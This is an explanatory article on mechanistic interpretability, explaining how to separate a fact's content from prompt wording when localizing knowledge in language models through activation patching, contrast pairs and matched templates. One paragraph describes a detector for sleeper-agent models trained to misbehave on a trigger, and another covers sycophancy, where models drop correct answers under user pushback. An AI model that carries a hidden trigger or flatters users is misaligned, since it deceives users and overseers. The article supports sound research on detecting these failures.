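# Separating content from surface form when localizing knowledge in language models

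## What a localization claim says and how wording can mislead it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Given the words "The Colosseum is in the city of", a capable model continues with "Rome". Localization is the attempt to find which parts of a model are responsible for a behaviour or a piece of knowledge such as this one. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers usually state their results as short claims, such as "this neuron holds the fact" or "these layers recall it". In one of the best-known examples, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues argued that GPT models recall facts about a subject in a band of middle layers.

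Localization claims are hard to establish because every prompt has both content and surface form. The content is what the prompt is about, and the surface form is the wording, grammar, length, format and language used to express it. A part of the model that matters for the Colosseum prompt may matter because of either one.

### The parts that a claim can name

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer updates it by addition:

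$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the two added terms are the outputs of the layer's attention heads and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while the MLP works on one position at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which an attention head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, where an MLP layer can then combine them into a stronger signal for the Golden Gate Bridge.

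Inside the MLP, one matrix expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and another matrix shrinks the result back to the original size. The entries in the longer list are called neurons. An activation is any value the model computes between input and output, whether a single neuron's value or a whole vector. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

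A localization claim can be about a component (a neuron, an attention head or a layer) or a direction, which is a particular weighted combination of activations. Researchers turned to directions partly because single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that one neuron frequently responds to several apparently unrelated concepts.

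Meng and colleagues write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, so the example above becomes (Colosseum, located in, Rome). To get the fact out of a model, a researcher puts the subject into a template, a sentence frame with a slot, such as "X is in the city of". The model receives only the resulting sentence, not the triple, which is pure content.

### Four kinds of evidence

Gradient attribution takes the least computation. A gradient measures how fast an output, such as the logit of "Rome", changes as an activation changes, and one backward pass computes it for every activation. Researchers have long used gradients to identify the influential words or pixels of an input. The same calculation can score internal components, and the search for "knowledge neurons", single neurons tied to a fact, relies on it. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional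 linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, use a version that estimates what would happen if a component's activation changed from its value $z$ on one prompt to its value $z'$ on another. The estimate is $(z' - z)^\top \nabla m$, where $m$ is the output under study and $\nabla m$ is its gradient at the point where the activation arrives. This is a linear approximation to a nonlinear function. Hanna and colleagues consider it often inaccurate, so they instead compute the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that different attribution methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction.

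Activation patching actually makes the change. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these techniques to non-experts, describes it as three passes through the model. The first runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and saves the activations. The second runs "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves toward "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers repeat the procedure across layers and positions to map where patching has this effect.

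Causal tracing, introduced by Meng and colleagues, is a variant that needs only one real prompt. A clean run records all the activations. A corrupted run adds enough random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens that the model usually no longer produces the correct answer. A third run keeps the noise but restores a single internal state to its clean value. That state's indirect effect is the increase in the correct answer's probability from the second run to the third. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token position, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. This gap is the main reason for locating factual recall in middle-layer MLPs.

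To measure differences in average activation, a researcher averages a component's activations over each of two sets of prompts and subtracts one mean from the other. Doing this neuron by neuron, as in the "localizers" that brain researchers use, identifies the neurons that respond most differently to the two sets. Doing it with whole activation vectors gives a direction. In an example from Barez and colleagues, researchers take the mean activation on prompts that a model refuses and subtract the mean on matched prompts that it answers. They can add the resulting direction to the residual stream to make refusal more likely. The subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the sets, including differences that nobody intended.

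Probes are small classifiers, often logistic regressions, that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a statement is true. A probe that succeeds on new examples shows that the information is present in those activations in a form the classifier can extract. It does not show that the model uses the information, and Barez and colleagues recommend probes as a source of hypotheses to test with patching and other interventions. A probe can also succeed by detecting a different property that was correlated with the intended one in its training examples.

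### Three contrasts for one fact

Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head (removes its contribution, for instance by setting it to zero) and the model no longer completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". This result alone doesn't show that the head stores the fact. The head may have carried the information that the text is in English, or that the sentence states a location and a place name should come next. It may just raise the logit of "Rome" in many contexts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that ablation disturbs the model if the component matters for anything the prompt carries. Subject, relation, grammar, template and likely answer all occur together in the prompt, and as long as they do, each is a confound for the others, meaning that it varies with the feature under study and could explain the result equally well.

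A second prompt separates them. A contrast pair is two prompts designed to differ in one chosen respect and match in the others. Heimersheim and Nanda offer three prompts to pair with the Colosseum prompt.

The Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" refers to the same landmark as the English prompt but in a different language. Patching activations from the Italian run into the English one locates the components that track which language the text is in. The components that look up where the Colosseum is may well do the same thing in both runs. If so, patching their activations makes little difference, and the experiment doesn't detect them.

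A same-template-different-fact control changes the landmark in a prompt such as "The Louvre is in" while keeping the language, grammar and template fixed. This cancels whatever the template contributes and locates the components that process the landmark and recall information about it. But the expected answer changes along with the landmark, so the control will find both a component that identifies the museum and one near the end of the model that only makes the word "Paris" a more likely output.

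The third partner prompt keeps the subject and changes the relation. Both prompts begin with the Colosseum, but the right answer to one is its city, "Rome", and the right answer to the other is its country, "Italy". With this pair, the experiment locates the part of the model that selects which attribute of the Colosseum to retrieve.

A careless write-up could say that any of these results shows where the model stores the Colosseum's location. The Italian experiment gives no support for that claim, and the city-and-country experiment concerns how the model picks an attribute. Only the Louvre comparison comes close to supporting it, and it still needs a further test to separate the landmark from the answer word.

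Patching between two prompts cannot detect what the prompts share, however much the model depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that respond differently to Merkel and Biden. It misses components that represent that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. A component with no patching effect may therefore still matter to the fact, and a positive result is evidence only about the difference between the two prompts. A complete localization claim has to name that difference and the range of prompts on which the researcher measured it.

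The other methods have the same problem. A gradient score computed on one prompt involves no contrast, so it doesn't separate the different reasons a neuron might affect the answer. Average differences and probes contrast two sets of prompts. If the true statements in a dataset tend to be shorter than the false ones, the resulting "truth" direction may partly represent length.

### Where matched contrasts come from

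Linguists have long reasoned this way. The English words "let" and "lit" differ only in their vowel and mean different things, so the two vowels must be separate units of sound in English. Mid-twentieth-century phonologists used such minimal pairs to work out the sound systems of languages they did not yet know.

In psychology the idea goes back to the nineteenth-century scientist Franciscus Donders. He compared how quickly people react to a signal with how quickly they react when they must also make a choice, and took the difference as the time needed for choosing (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015, *Donders is dead*). Brain imaging researchers adopted the same logic. If measured activity is a sum of parts, $A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_n$, and a baseline task involves all of them except $A_1$, then subtracting the baseline leaves $A_1$. In a landmark 1988 study described in *A review and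 synthesis of the first 20 years*, Petersen and colleagues had people view single words passively, repeat them, or produce a related verb, such as "eat" for "cake". They compared these tasks to assign word forms, meaning and articulation to different brain areas.

The weak point of subtraction is pure insertion, the assumption that the second task adds exactly one mental operation and leaves the rest unchanged. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) argued that this assumption does not hold for the way neurons carry out mental processes. *Mind the gap*, a paper on creativity research, gives an example of how it fails. Studies that compare solving problems by sudden insight and by analysis treat insight as a single extra component, when it also involves getting stuck and then restructuring the problem. Donders already had misgivings in 1868, after repetitions of much the same experiment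 gave very different results.

This sort of reasoning suits language models better than brains, because the residual stream is a sum and a researcher can copy an activation exactly. The assumption can still fail. For example, replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" may change the number of tokens in the prompt, or introduce a landmark that the model has learned less about.

A third influence is the distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024). Formal competence is command of a language's rules and regularities, such as knowing to write "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before the verb. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of facts. The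 paper bases the distinction on evidence from the human brain. A network of frontal and temporal areas responds when people read or hear sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or listen to music. People who have lost almost all language after a stroke can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

If language models had the same division, localizing facts would be much easier, because researchers could set the grammar region aside and search the rest. Hanna and colleagues looked for this division in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each of five formal and five functional tasks, they extracted a circuit, a small subnetwork that reproduces at least 85% of the full model's performance on the task. The formal task of subject-verb agreement paired "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", and the functional task of world knowledge paired one country with another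 and asked for the capital. They then measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they shared divided by the number found in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task, a small difference. There was more support for a division on a second measure, where circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than functional ones. Because the evidence is mixed, researchers can't assume that grammar and facts sit in separate places, and they have to separate the two in each experiment.

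### What a wrong location costs

After locating facts, Meng and colleagues edited them with ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single middle-layer MLP so that the model associates, say, the Space Needle with Paris. If the chosen MLP processes the sentence template more than the fact, the edit could change the answers for other subjects in the same template, or fail when a user rephrases the question. Barez and colleagues report that early editing methods, including ROME, substantially damaged models' general abilities, and that even a mechanism confirmed by intervention may not give reliable control over the behaviour.

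A developer who monitors a model's activations for signs of deception also needs to know what the signal responds to. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. The detector uses a direction in the model's activations, computed as the average difference between a few prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. It separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Its makers explain that the two kinds of input lie so far apart inside the model that many directions would separate them. The detector is therefore useful as an alarm, but its high score is weak evidence that the direction represents danger.

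*Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (2026) reports a signal that a control experiment traced mostly to the wording of the prompts. The study used the Jacobian lens, which translates an internal activation into the words it inclines the model to produce. In the first experiment, words for "false" surged when two sources in a prompt conflicted, as though the model had reached a verdict it did not state. The follow-up kept the sentence frame word for word but made the second source agree with the first. Even without conflict, the frame raised the weight on "false" by a factor of roughly 250 to 3,000 over plain factual prompts at all nine layers examined. Real conflict raised it only about another tenfold, with marginal statistical significance. An apparent sign of lasting uncertainty was just as strong for true beliefs as for false ones, and came from the grammar of the phrase "the answer to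 whether ... is".

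## Choosing what to hold fixed and what to change between prompts

Suppose a neuron in a middle layer has a high activation on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and a researcher wants to claim that it responds to the fact (Colosseum, located in, Rome). The first step is to list the other explanations: the neuron may respond to the Colosseum alone, to Rome, to the relation, to the wording or to nearly all English text. The researcher then needs, for each one, a prompt on which it predicts a different activation from the original claim. If the neuron responds to Rome, its activation should stay high on a prompt about the Trevi Fountain. If it responds to the wording, its activation should stay high when the Louvre replaces the Colosseum. Without a prompt that distinguishes an explanation from the original claim, the experiment can't rule that explanation out, however many facts the dataset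 contains.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found a gap of this kind in SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give up a correct answer when a user objects. SycEval compares objections made before the model answers with objections made afterwards, and attributes the difference to timing. But in the two weakest of its four versions of the objection, only the early one names the answer the user prefers. Gupta and colleagues call this a template confound. Reanalysing the old data cannot remove it, so they wrote the missing prompt, a late objection that names an answer. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's assertion by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, and with naming held fixed, the effect of timing reversed in three of five model conditions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the naming effect was nearly 50 points at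 the two weak strengths and only a few points at the two strong ones, where SycEval's late objection already names an answer. The study measured only behaviour, but anyone who used SycEval's original prompts to locate components for "timing" would pick up components that respond to a named answer.

### What cancels in a comparison

A simple additive model makes clear what each comparison can reveal. Let $a(f,t)$ be a component's activation on a prompt that expresses fact $f$ in template $t$:

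$$a(f,t) = \mu + \alpha_f + \beta_t + \gamma_{f,t} + \varepsilon_{f,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation over the facts and templates in the set. The fact effect $\alpha_f$ is how far fact $f$ moves the activation from that average, and the template effect $\beta_t$ is how far template $t$ moves it. The interaction $\gamma_{f,t}$ captures what is specific to one fact in one template, such as the response of a neuron that fires only on the exact phrase "Colosseum is in". By definition, the $\alpha$ terms sum to zero over the facts, the $\beta$ terms sum to zero over the templates, and the $\gamma$ terms sum to zero over either the facts or the templates.

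The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise. A model produces the same activations every time it reads the same prompt, apart from rounding, so the noise here comes from details that the fact and template labels don't cover, such as a comma or an extra opening word. With only one prompt for each combination of fact and template, a researcher cannot separate $\gamma$ from $\varepsilon$.

Statisticians call this form two-way analysis of variance. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) applies it to whole activation vectors, with the position in the text and the text itself as the two factors. It can also describe attribution scores or ablation effects if the researcher picks a scale on which effects roughly add. Logits are usually safer than probabilities, because a probability close to 1 has little room to rise.

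Now keep the template and change only the fact:

$$a(1,t) - a(2,t) = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) + (\gamma_{1,t} - \gamma_{2,t}) + (\varepsilon_{1,t} - \varepsilon_{2,t})$$

Both $\mu$ and $\beta_t$ appear in each activation, so they cancel. This is why the same-template-different-fact control removes the template's contribution, along with whatever the component does on every prompt. Keeping the fact and changing only the template gives the paraphrase control:

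$$a(f,1) - a(f,2) = (\beta_1 - \beta_2) + (\gamma_{f,1} - \gamma_{f,2}) + (\varepsilon_{f,1} - \varepsilon_{f,2})$$

This time $\mu$ and the fact effect $\alpha_f$ cancel, so we can't use the result to tell whether the component responds to the fact. A result near zero suggests only that the wording makes little difference.

Neither subtraction removes the interaction. Averaging the first difference over all $T$ templates does, because the $\gamma$ terms sum to zero. It leaves $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2$ and some noise, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ if it is independent from prompt to prompt. This guarantee covers only the templates in the set, and the interaction may return with a template that nobody tried. To measure it, the researcher checks whether changing the fact has the same effect in two templates:

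$$[a(1,1) - a(2,1)] - [a(1,2) - a(2,2)] = \gamma_{1,1} - \gamma_{2,1} - \gamma_{1,2} + \gamma_{2,2} + \text{noise}$$

The template can have a large effect. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) put 500 questions from each of several datasets into 12 templates with the same meaning and ran them through models of up to 4 billion parameters. The template typically influenced the logits more than the question did. In one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between the activations of two prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers. Some of that growth may only reflect larger activations overall, which Song and Zhong report increase more than a hundredfold in GPT-2. Most of the templates were for multiple-choice questions, which leave more room for variation than "X is in the city of". Even so, a high activation on a single prompt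 may be due more to the template than to the fact.

### Four prompts and several neurons

The smallest useful design crosses two facts with two templates. For example, the facts could be the locations of the Colosseum and the Louvre, and the templates could be "X is in the city of" and "Tourists visit X in the city of". In the invented readings below, all three neurons have a value of 4 on the first prompt, so that prompt alone cannot distinguish them.

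| Neuron | Colosseum, first template | Colosseum, second template | Louvre, first template | Louvre, second template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A follows the fact | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B follows the template | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C fires on everything | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the model's terms, A has an average of 2 and a fact effect of +2 for the Colosseum. B has an average of 2 and a template effect of +2 for the first template. C has an average of 4 and no other effects.

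A paraphrase control compares the two Colosseum readings. The difference is 0 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C, so the control rules out B, the template neuron, but not A or C. A researcher who used only this control would mistakenly report C as a neuron for the Colosseum fact. This could happen in practice, because the search for knowledge neurons refines its candidates with paraphrases of a single fact.

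The same-template-different-fact control compares the Colosseum and the Louvre in the first template. The difference is 4 for A and 0 for B and C. A component's selectivity is the gap between its reading on the target and its reading on matched controls. By this measure, only A is selective for the fact.

The same-template control is not enough on its own, as two more imaginary neurons show. One has an activation of 4 on the Colosseum in the first template and 0 on the other three prompts. It passes the same-template control, and only the paraphrase reveals that it responds to one exact phrase. The other has an activation of 4 on every prompt except the Louvre in the first template. It passes both controls, and only the fourth prompt reveals that changing the fact makes no difference in the second template. Studies of evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell a test from real use) cross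 content with format in the same 2×2 design.

Some methods rely on paraphrases alone, without counterfactual prompts. To find circuits, *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages gradients over several wordings of each prompt and then finds the directions that the averaged gradients share. On a well-known task in GPT-2 small, where the model has to work out which of two people receives something, the ten highest-ranked attention heads all belonged to the circuit that earlier work had established. Averaging over wordings reduces the template effect, but it doesn't subtract anything, so a component like neuron C can stay in the ranking. A second analysis addresses this by comparing tasks, and it classes much of the attention in early layers as universal. The method avoids building counterfactuals for each task, but it still needs other content for comparison to identify what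 is specific to one task.

### Separating a fact from its subject, answer and relation

Neuron A passes every test in the square, but the Louvre prompts change both the subject and the answer, and all four prompts use the same relation. Neuron A may therefore respond to the subject alone or the answer alone.

Two more prompts separate these possibilities. "The Trevi Fountain is in the city of" has the same answer but a different subject. If A stays at 4, it probably responds to Rome or to something else the two landmarks share. "The Colosseum is in the country of" has the same subject but a different relation. If A stays at 4, it probably responds to the Colosseum. A component specific to the whole fact should drop on both prompts. Statistically, this makes a fact an interaction between subject and relation, so the researcher needs a second square with relations in place of templates. City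 and country are similar enough that a component for the Colosseum's location in general might respond to both. A more distant relation, such as the building's material, helps distinguish this component from one that responds to the Colosseum whatever the relation.

Real models contain components with these partial patterns. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied factual recall in Pythia-2.8B with direct logit attribution, which calculates how much a component's output adds to each logit. They also split each attention head's contribution by source token. In subject heads, the subject's tokens contributed on average more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens. These heads extract the same attributes whatever relation the prompt specifies, and some still raise the logit of "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation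 heads have the opposite ratio. On prompts about capital cities, they raise the logits of many cities at once, with little change from one country to the next. A subject head could pass every test in the first square, and only changing the relation would show that it extracts the same attributes regardless.

A relation head would fail the same-template control, even though it contributes to the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues find that the correct answer wins because contributions from several components add up in its favor, even when no single component ranks it first. There may therefore be no single component that has the pattern of the whole fact. Chughtai and colleagues also point to a related omission in the study that established the two-person circuit, which isolated how the model picks the right name but left out how it comes to predict a name at all.

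The choice of control also affects what a study finds. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes a search for neurons for an entity that keeps the subject fixed and varies the relation. For many entities, it found a few such neurons in early layers. Earlier searches used paraphrases of one fact, which alone cannot distinguish a neuron for the Colosseum from a neuron for the Colosseum's location.

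There is a further complication on the relation side. The template "X is in the city of" expresses a relation in a particular wording, so the same-template control subtracts both. The template effect has two parts:

$$\beta_t = \rho_r + \omega_t$$

Here $\rho_r$ is the effect of relation $r$ and $\omega_t$ is the effect of the wording. If every relation has only one wording, the two effects always occur as the same sum, and adding more subjects won't separate them. With several wordings for each relation, the researcher can average over the wordings to compare relations. The spread among wordings of one relation then suggests how large a difference wording alone can produce.

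In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons tied to relations such as "company CEO" in Llama 2 models. For each of 12 relations, they ranked neurons by how well their activations distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about the others, then set the top 3,000 to zero. For most relations, accuracy fell on 50 new prompts whose subjects had not been used in the ranking. They attributed the drop to the relation because both sets of prompts shared it. But the sets also shared wording, since both used forms such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". When they translated the new prompts into five languages, accuracy still fell in nearly all of them, which counts against an explanation based on English wording. The type of subject remains a problem, because every prompt about a CEO also mentions a company, and their CEO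 neurons overlapped with neurons they identified separately for the concept of a company.

The table lists prompts to compare with "The Colosseum is in the city of".

| Prompt | Keeps | Changes | Rules out, if the component behaves as claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "Tourists visit the Colosseum in the city of" | Subject, relation, answer | Wording | A response to one sentence frame |
| Same template, different fact: "The Louvre is in the city of" | Wording, relation, type of answer | Subject and answer | A response to the template, to the relation or to all text |
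| Same answer, another subject: "The Trevi Fountain is in the city of" | Wording, relation, answer | Subject | A response to "Rome" |
| Same subject, another relation: "The Colosseum is in the country of" | Subject and most of the wording | Relation and answer | A response to the Colosseum whatever the question |
| Other relation reworded: "The country that is home to the Colosseum is" | Subject and the other relation | Wording of that relation | A difference in wording mistaken for a difference in relation |
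| Neutral word: "The building is in the city of" | Wording, relation and the answers under comparison | Landmark, replaced by a word with no strong association | A general preference for "Rome" over "Paris" |
| Filler: "The weather was mild. The Colosseum is in the city of" | The whole original prompt | Length and position | An effect of length or position |

### Matching the prompts in practice

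Much of the work is keeping other features from changing along with the intended one. Zhang and colleagues built paraphrases to compare their method with patching, and turned several matching requirements into rules that a script can check. Each paraphrase must end with the same token as the original and mention the key entity the same number of times. The two prompts in a contrast pair must be byte-identical outside the slot. The frame must not contain words that give away the answer, such as a country name when the answer is a country, or introduce a new figure such as a narrator. A language model drafted the templates, and the researchers discarded any that failed the script's checks or their own review. They chose fixed templates because a model that rewrites each prompt freely may drop a modifier or replace a name with a pronoun.

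These rules allow paraphrases of different lengths. One of the resulting frames, "Encyclopedia sources note that Ashgabat, the capital of", moves the city several tokens to the right. Song and Zhong's results suggest that the effect of such a shift could depend on the model. Relative to the activations as a whole, the position term had a size of 0.84 in GPT-2 on web text, but only 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. Patching also requires the positions to correspond. If "Colosseum" has three tokens and its replacement has two, copying activations position by position puts them at the wrong words. Researchers usually select names with equal token counts in the model's own tokenizer, or align the prompts at the last token of the subject.

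When one condition contains an extra instruction, prompt length also needs to be controlled. Gupta and colleagues did this by adding a sentence of similar length that gives no instruction. They also found that an instruction's position matters. On the same 36 questions, moving the answer-format instruction from the user's objection to the original question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave in to the objection by 19.0 percentage points and lowered the rate for Qwen3-4B by 7.8 points. The instruction's wording also differed slightly between the two positions, so position may not explain all of the change.

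Differences in word frequency are harder to notice than differences in length. In most relations that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied, facts that survived ablation appeared more often in a large text collection than facts that did not. The difference was statistically significant in the 13-billion-parameter model (p = 0.03) but not in the 7-billion-parameter one (p = 0.11). Pairing a famous landmark with an obscure one may therefore produce a difference that comes from familiarity. The two answers also need to be of the same type. If one prompt calls for a city and the other for a year, the comparison will also pick up components that distinguish places from numbers.

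For grammar, researchers can start from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 generated sentence pairs. Each pair contrasts an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Each set isolates one grammatical contrast, and the two sentences in a pair have equal length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Without these limits, a model might assign one sentence a higher probability just because it is shorter or has more common words. Where possible, complementary sets change different words, so that one alters the noun in "that chair" and another alters the determiner. Twenty people judged a sample of pairs from every set, and the majority judgment matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time.

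Some of the generated sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the effect should cancel. The lengths need another check before patching, because BLiMP counts vocabulary entries rather than words, and "drop by" is one entry, just like "visit". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) applied the search for knowledge neurons to BLiMP pairs and found that in BERT, an earlier language model, grammar neurons lay mostly in the same top layers as fact neurons.

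Neutral words are useful when the researcher wants to keep both the right and the wrong answer fixed. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) uses prompts modelled on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The definition favours "forest", while the word's ordinary meaning favours "hospital". In the control, a neutral word such as "class" replaces "doctor" in both places, and the researcher still compares "forest" with "hospital". Interference is the drop in the score $\log P(\text{forest}) - \log P(\text{hospital})$ from the neutral prompt to the conflicting one. For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the score was 16.78 with "class" and 8.03 with "doctor", a drop of 8.75. The average drop over six neutral words was 8.61, so the choice of neutral word mattered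 little in this example.

The full set has 176 items in four wrappers: a game rule, a glossary entry, a technical document and a definition for one passage. Wang chose the neutral words separately for each item, because even "thing" or "object" can be a plausible choice in some contexts. All 11 models showed interference on average, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. Interference also appeared in every wrapper, but it averaged 3.15 for the game rule and 1.75 for the technical document. Testing only one of these wrappers would have given the right direction for the effect but a misleading estimate of its size.

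Using several templates is even more important for localization, because the components themselves may change. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports circuits for 1,000 samples of the same task in different templates. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two distinct groups according to template. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found much more stability in larger models that rate text. In Qwen2.5-7B, 74.9% of the connections overlapped between the circuits for the original and reworded instructions of one task, compared with 65–70% for circuits from two halves of the original data and under 5% for random circuits. The difference between the papers may come from the models, the tasks or the extent of the rewording, but in any case researchers cannot assume stability in advance. The comparison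 between two halves of the data is worth copying because it shows how much disagreement to expect when the wording stays the same. Reporting each template separately also helps, because an average can hide two different sets of components.

### Why matched pairs can still mislead

Prompts cannot be matched perfectly, because changing one thing in a sentence nearly always changes others. For example, the Colosseum and the Louvre differ in age, country, purpose and the language of their names, and the fact effect $\alpha_f$ includes all of these differences. Stricter matching leaves fewer items, and results from those items may not hold for the rest. Wang's patching experiments needed single-token words, prompts of equal length and items that already showed interference, and for one model only 14 of the 80 antonym pairs qualified.

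The alternative is to let some features vary, use many pairs in which they vary in different directions, and adjust for them statistically. In Wang's regression, a difference in word frequency between the answers clearly predicted interference, but a difference in token count did not. Researchers can adjust only for features they have thought to measure. Wang points out that even this careful set has a confound. The prompts with opposites ask for "a synonym of" the word and the others ask for "a word related to" it, so differences between the groups may come from the question.

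A well-matched pair can also consist of two sentences that the model would never produce. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, showed this by testing hypotheses they had good reason to think false, including that English-to-German translation systems often replace nouns with *Ding* ("thing") and that they use the genitive case after prepositions that require the dative. Both errors are very rare in actual machine translations. The researchers introduced each error into correct human translations and checked whether the system scored the original or the altered version higher. Smaller systems trained on the output of larger ones preferred the *Ding* version in 5.3% of pairs and the wrong genitive in 8.8%. When the pairs were built from machine translations instead, the figures fell to 1.3% and 0.4%.

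The human translations were good German, but they were unlike what the systems produce. For one sentence about a committee vote, a system gave its own translation a score of −0.09, the human translation −3.61 and the version with *Ding* −2.34. The error scored higher only in a comparison between two sentences that were both very improbable under the system. Leaving out whole clauses was a real weakness that remained with machine-generated pairs, where these smaller systems still scored the shortened version higher in 13.7% of cases. Vamvas and Sennrich therefore recommend machine-generated pairs for predicting what a system will write, human-written pairs for testing how it handles unusual input, and evidence from a more natural setting before drawing any conclusion about knowledge or ability.

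Their experiments concern outputs, but the same caution applies to components. If the model assigns a very low probability to "Tourists visit the Colosseum in the city of", the activations on that prompt may not be typical of how it recalls the fact. The researcher can check how probable each prompt is and discard the extreme cases. Testing an implausible hypothesis is useful here too. For example, the researcher can divide the prompts into two groups at random, run the whole localization procedure on that meaningless distinction, and count how many components pass.

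Natural text is more varied than any list of templates. A news report, a travel guide and a school essay mention the Colosseum's location in different words, at different positions and for different purposes. If a neuron responds across such passages but not to similar passages about other places, the claim about what it encodes no longer depends on a few templates. But natural text also reintroduces the earlier confounds, since passages about the Colosseum tend to mention gladiators, emperors and Italy, so it cannot replace the matched pairs.

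A compromise is to edit natural sentences. Warstadt and colleagues describe an earlier dataset made by taking sentences from Wikipedia and changing only the number of the verb, which gives natural variety and a controlled contrast. They add that the approach does not extend beyond agreement. It is also difficult to use for facts. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Trevi Fountain" in an encyclopedia sentence about gladiators makes the sentence false or strange, so the researcher has to choose sentences whose other words suit both landmarks.

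## Checking that the model recalls the fact before tracing it

The contrast between the Colosseum and the Louvre depends on the model recalling where each landmark is, and a correct answer does not show that it does. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a model may continue with "Sweden" because it has learned where Lindgren was born, because her name sounds Swedish, or because it often gives that answer after "was born in". If the model is guessing from how the name sounds, an experiment on this prompt will find the components that respond to Swedish-sounding names. The researcher could easily mistake them for the components that store Lindgren's birthplace.

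### Right answers from names and templates

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, queried BERT for the native language of several French-speaking actors. BERT predicted "French" for Jean Marais, but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi and "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez. These predictions show name bias, where the model relies on the name itself rather than on facts about the person. Jean is a typical French name, so the one correct prediction is weak evidence that BERT had learned anything about Marais.

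To measure how much BERT relies on helpful names, Poerner and colleagues removed questions from LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. They first deleted every question whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. For facts such as native language and birthplace, they then had BERT complete "Jean is a common name in the following language:" and deleted the fact if the right answer was among the top three for either part of the name. BERT's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. This drop is better explained by the loss of helpful names than by the remaining questions being harder, because accuracy hardly changed (29.1% to 28.2%) for a version of BERT in which a vector learned from Wikipedia replaced the subject's name.

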